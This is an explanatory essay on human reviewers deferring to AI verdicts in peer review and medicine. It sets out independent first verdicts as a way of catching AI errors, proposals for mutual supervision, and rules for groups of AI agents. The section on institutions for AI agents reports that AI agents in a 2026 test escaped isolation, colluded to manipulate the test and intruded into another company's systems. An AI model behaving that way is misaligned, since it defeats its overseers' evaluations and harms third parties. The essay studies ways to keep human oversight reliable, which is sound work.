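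Lange also worries that people who rely on a faulty AI may never discover the fault. A human expert who is mistaken may hesitate or contradict herself, while an AI may show no such signs. This is less true of language models, whose answers can include doubts and reasons, though these don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. A preemptionist can add that we should defer only to systems with a proven record, so a faulty one wouldn't qualify. But a record goes out of date when the system or the cases change, and if every reviewer copies the AI, nobody produces the separate verdicts that could reveal a decline in its accuracy. This seems to be the most serious objection. It applies to everyone deferring, since one reviewer who copies a good system does little harm.

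Lange also objects that a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an AI's unexplained diagnosis has nothing to put in its place, so she depends on the AI without understanding the case. But she can leave her reasons out of her verdict without forgetting them, just as Dellsén's doctor could set aside a colleague's diagnosis. The objection is stronger when reviewers owe someone an explanation. For example, when a journal rejects a paper, the author needs to know what was wrong with it.

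Experiments on careless copying don't settle this question. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Klingbeil and others found in 2024 that people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning. Under preemptionism, people should copy a system only when it is demonstrably better than they are, so this result is evidence against preemptionism only if the recommendations came from such a system.

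For many questions reviewers face, nobody can show that an AI is better. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues sort ten common reviewing criteria by how reliably anyone can establish the right answer when the decision is made. They think this is relatively easy only for completeness of reporting. The evidence is limited for technical soundness and reproducibility, and doesn't yet exist for novelty and significance. An AI could build a record of 95% accuracy at spotting statistical errors, but it is hard to see how it could build one at judging whether a research question is worth asking.

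### One reason among others

Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the reviewer adds the AI's verdict to her own reasons. In the version he defends, she still defers by default to a system with an established advantage. She withholds or reconsiders deference if the claim lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or she has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider. Lange thinks few current systems have earned this default, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

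In the example, a reviewer who weighs all the evidence usually reaches the same verdict as one who copies the AI. The AI's answer counts 19 to 1 in favour of whatever it supports, and the reviewer's counts 4 to 1. When they disagree, the combined odds are 19 to 4 in the AI's favour, so a reviewer who knows only how reliable each is on average should always side with the AI.

The two views give different advice when she knows more than that. Suppose she has found an arithmetical error in the paper, and is right 99% of the time in such cases. The odds that her answer is right are then 99 to 1, and the combined odds are about 5 to 1 in her favour. A strict preemptionist would tell her to ignore the error. The total evidence view is more plausible here, provided she can tell which of her judgements deserve this much confidence. Lange also suggests that she could give the AI the missing consideration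 and ask it to reassess, which helps only if the AI doesn't back down whenever someone objects.

Neither view covers how an organiser can keep reviewers independent. Under Lange's rule, a reviewer who disagrees with a better system will follow it unless she has a special reason to disagree. That may be sensible, but the organiser will see two votes for the same answer and will not know that her own assessment differed.

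### The reviewer as an alarm

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still help catch its mistakes if someone records the verdict she reached before deferring. In the example, her separate verdict differs from the AI's in 23% of cases, and those cases contain 80% of the AI's errors. An organiser could therefore correct most of the AI's mistakes by rechecking only these cases. In the other 77%, where the two agree, the AI is right about 98.7% of the time.

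The alarm depends on the reviewer not giving way. If she sees the AI's verdict first and gives way in three of every four disagreements, whoever is right, her recorded verdicts flag only 20% of its errors. The organiser will also be slower to notice if the AI gets worse. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, the rate of disagreement rises from 23% to 29% with an independent reviewer, but only from about 6% to 7% with one who gives way this often.

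Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone and people and AI systems learn from many of the same sources. The table shows how the alarm changes as the correlation between errors rises, using the formula for shared errors that Gorbett and colleagues applied to pairs of AI models.

| Correlation between the errors | Cases in which the verdicts differ | AI errors flagged by an independent reviewer | AI errors flagged if she gives way in three of four disagreements |
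|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 45% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 10% | 3% |

At a correlation of about 0.46, the highest possible with these error rates, the reviewer is wrong every time the AI is, so the alarm catches none of the AI's errors. It still goes off falsely in 15% of cases. Hiding the AI's verdict from her would not help, because she would make the same errors without seeing it. An organiser therefore needs to measure how many of the AI's known errors reviewers catch when they work alone. Reviewers' overall accuracy is a poor guide because it is 80% in every row of the table.

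Recording the reviewer's verdict doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. A hospital can treat patients according to the AI's diagnosis in ordinary cases, keep the doctor's separate diagnosis on file, and investigate when the two differ. This lets the hospital choose the best way to make treatment decisions separately from the best way to check the AI.

### Protecting a separate verdict

The most direct protection is to record the reviewer's verdict before she sees the AI's. Comparing her first and final verdicts then shows how often she switches to the AI's verdict and, when the truth later emerges, whether she does so more readily when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Having to answer first may also make her examine the case more closely. Chan and Markou suggested that simultaneous voting had this effect on drug committees. She might cling to her first answer afterwards, although Liu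 and colleagues found no significant evidence of this in their trial with the fake paper. An organiser who can't collect separate verdicts on every case could ask for them on a random sample. This would help to track the AI's reliability, but would catch individual mistakes only in the sampled cases.

An AI can also give its observations before its verdict, or give no verdict, as at the AAAI-26 conference. Observations give the reviewer something to check, but they also direct her attention. If the AI lists five flaws, she may look hard at those five and miss a sixth. Showing the observations after she has recorded a first verdict is therefore safer.

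When the reviewer can't check the observations herself, the AI could present the best case for each answer. An opposing argument may show her which step to doubt, and reading both sides made people more sceptical in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues. But an AI that is nearly always right would spend half its effort arguing for something false, and might do so convincingly. It is therefore better to present both sides only when the reviewer and the AI already disagree.

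If the reviewer changes her verdict, the system can ask her why. A chair can check a reason such as "the comparison group was twenty years younger", while "the AI seemed confident" is a clear sign of deference. Such answers may be unreliable, as they were in the puzzle experiments. A log of what she had seen when she recorded each verdict is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on her memory or candour.

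Finally, the system can report a disagreement between the reviewer and the AI to the chair without first asking them to settle on a joint answer. A joint answer could hide the disagreement, as in the model by Catonini and colleagues. If the chair knows about it, they can order another test or ask a specialist.

Resolving the conflict is harder than noticing it. In the example with independent errors, the AI is right in 83% of disagreements, so a chair who resolves them correctly less than 83% of the time will make the final decisions less accurate than the AI's own. Asking one more reviewer isn't enough, because if two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time separately contradict the AI, the AI still has a 54% chance of being right. If three do, they have a 77% chance of being right. A chair therefore needs either several separate assessments or better evidence than the first reviewer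 had, and both take time.

### The proposal for mutual supervision

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a system that combines several of these protections. They want to stop anyone who criticises a paper, human or AI, from deciding alone how much the criticism should count. The system has two tracks, with no access to each other's intermediate work.

In Track A, an AI writes a critique without a score. Human supervisors record where they agree or disagree with it and what it leaves out, then reach their own judgements. In Track B, people write the critiques. An AI infers what score each critique seems to support and checks whether the paper supports the reviewer's claims, whether the reviewer understood the paper, and whether the flaws are serious enough to justify their influence on the decision. The chair receives the results of both tracks, including any disagreements, and no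 formula combines them.

The proposal could also save work. A conference that now asks for four full reviews of each paper would need two, plus two human checks of an AI critique. If a check takes half as long as a review, the reviewers' total work falls by a quarter. If people filled every role, the four reviews and four checks would take 50% more work than the present system.

Wang and colleagues tried the system, using ChatGPT 5.1 as the AI, on one paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025 after its reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Four newly recruited supervisors handled Track A, and the original reviewers' comments served as the critiques in Track B. The AI did not see the original scores, so the reviewers' verdicts could not influence it.

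| Who judged | What they judged | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers | The paper | 3, 6, 6, 8 |
| Four supervisors (Track A) | The AI's critique, with the paper available | 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| The AI (Track B) | The original reviewers' comments | 6, 8, 6, 8 |
| The AI, in an extra test | Its own critique | 8 |

All four supervisors found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved the quality of their work. The fourth worried that the AI's critique might be biased. An experienced area chair rejected the paper again and found the decision no easier or harder than usual.

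The supervisors agreed much more closely than the original reviewers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the supervisors all read the same detailed critique, which could have anchored them near the borderline. Two of the four never opened the paper, so they had little chance of noticing a flaw that the AI had missed. Their agreement is weak evidence about the paper, for the same reason that Ruth's agreement with the statistician was. The proposal separates the two tracks, but the supervisors in Track A still share a critique. Asking each of them for a brief verdict on the paper before they read the critique would help, though it would use up some of the time saved.

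In Track B, the AI inferred a score of 6 from the comments of the reviewer who had given a 3, and flagged those comments as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. This might have alerted a chair to an unfair score. But the AI may just be lenient, since it never inferred a score lower than the reviewer's own and gave an 8 to a critique that led four people to give 5 or 6. The original scores also date from after the authors' reply, which the AI didn't see. The AI found problems in all four human critiques and none in its own, which supports having someone else check a critique but makes it hard to know how far to trust the AI's flags.

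The study used a single paper whose true merit nobody knows, so it could only show that people can carry out the procedure. To find out whether the procedure improves decisions, researchers would need to run it on many papers with known errors and compare the results with those of ordinary review.

### Institutions for AI agents

When AI agents review one another's work, keeping them separate can be difficult even for the company that runs them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with an incident from July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test. They found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate the test. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to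 learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them.

Törnberg's November 2026 paper proposes seven principles for the rules that govern groups of agents. The one most relevant to review panels concerns the independence of judgements. Organisers should record each reviewer's assessment before that reviewer sees the others, choose reviewers run by different operators and, where possible, built on different families of models, and record which model produced each assessment. Recording the model takes little effort and lets an organiser look for correlated errors afterwards. Using different families may help less than expected, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

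Other principles apply after the first assessments. Editors' authority should depend on their performance, and independent appeals should be able to overturn their decisions. Publication should count as a provisional judgement, and people who later find errors should be rewarded. Humans should set the goals and the acceptable risks. These measures matter because separate first assessments only reveal disagreements, and somebody must then have the power and the incentive to act on them.

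Törnberg accepts that principles drawn from human institutions may not work for AI agents, and proposes testing them. Researchers could give two identical groups of agents the same papers with planted errors, let the agents in one group discuss the papers while those in the other assess them separately, and count how many errors each group finds. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that applies several of the principles and publishes a log of its decisions. The paper describes the journal's rules but reports no results from it, so the principles remain plausible hypotheses.

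### What developers say they aim for

The companies that build the leading models say they want their models to support people's own judgement. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave. One of the revised description's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

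Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" when it privately decides what someone really wants. The model should instead point out information or consequences that the user may have overlooked. If a user is about to send an angry email, for instance, it can help them consider whether they will regret it, but the decision stays with them. An AI overseer acting similarly would point out a flaw the reviewer had overlooked and leave the verdict to her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

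*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, including encouraging users to think independently. Its first priority is safety, which Anthropic defines as not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. Human review of AI work is one such mechanism, and it can weaken without any misconduct by the model if reviewers get used to agreeing with the model.

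These aims are compatible with almost any of the designs above. A model that supports human agency might withhold its verdict until the reviewer has recorded hers, or might give it at once because she asked for it. Under OpenAI's Spec, models should also be faithful to what users intend, and a reviewer with ten papers left to read may well want a quick answer. The model may not have been told that she was supposed to answer first. The organisers know the intended order and can enforce it in their software, so they are better placed than the model's developer to keep reviewers independent.

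### What independence costs

Reaching separate verdicts takes time. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of 1,000 claims, or 333 hours in total. In the example with independent errors, she flags 40 of the AI's 50 mistakes, or about one every eight hours. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, she flags only 8 mistakes in the same time, or one every 42 hours. Her verdicts will still differ from the AI's on 206 claims, and the AI will be right about 198 of them. A chair reading through such a list will be tempted to stop. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the harm a mistake can do. Forty-two hours is little time to spend stopping a dangerous drug, but a lot to spend correcting a borderline decision about a conference paper.

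Independence reduces accuracy only if the reviewer's separate verdict controls the decision. The loss is greatest when she is much weaker than the AI and makes the final decision, because she then adds more mistakes than she removes. Organisers can avoid most of this loss by letting the AI's verdict stand until a better-informed check overturns it. They can do this only where the AI has a proven record, and someone must still take responsibility for the result.

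Reviewers who stop judging independently may lose the ability to judge. Lange calls this expertise atrophy and argues that the total evidence view reduces it, because reviewers must stay alert for reasons not to defer. But watching for exceptions probably maintains their skill less well than making diagnoses does. In the example, if the reviewer's accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, she will disagree with the AI on about 37% of claims instead of 23%, and will catch 65% of its errors instead of 80%. Regularly giving separate verdicts would keep reviewers in practice, but nobody yet knows how many they would need to give.

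Rules that require independence can also fail to produce it. A busy reviewer may enter a hasty first verdict just to unlock the AI's answer, or consult her own chatbot first, much as some ICML reviewers used language models despite a ban. If the chatbot runs on the same model as the official AI overseer, the organiser may count that model's opinion twice and mistake the agreement for human confirmation. Törnberg draws on the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who described in 1977 how organisations' formal structures can come to differ from what their members do.

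An organiser can check whether reviewers' first verdicts are their own by occasionally including cases where she knows the AI's verdict is wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of such errors when they work under supervision without any AI. If they catch only 20% in their normal work, many of their first verdicts are probably not their own.
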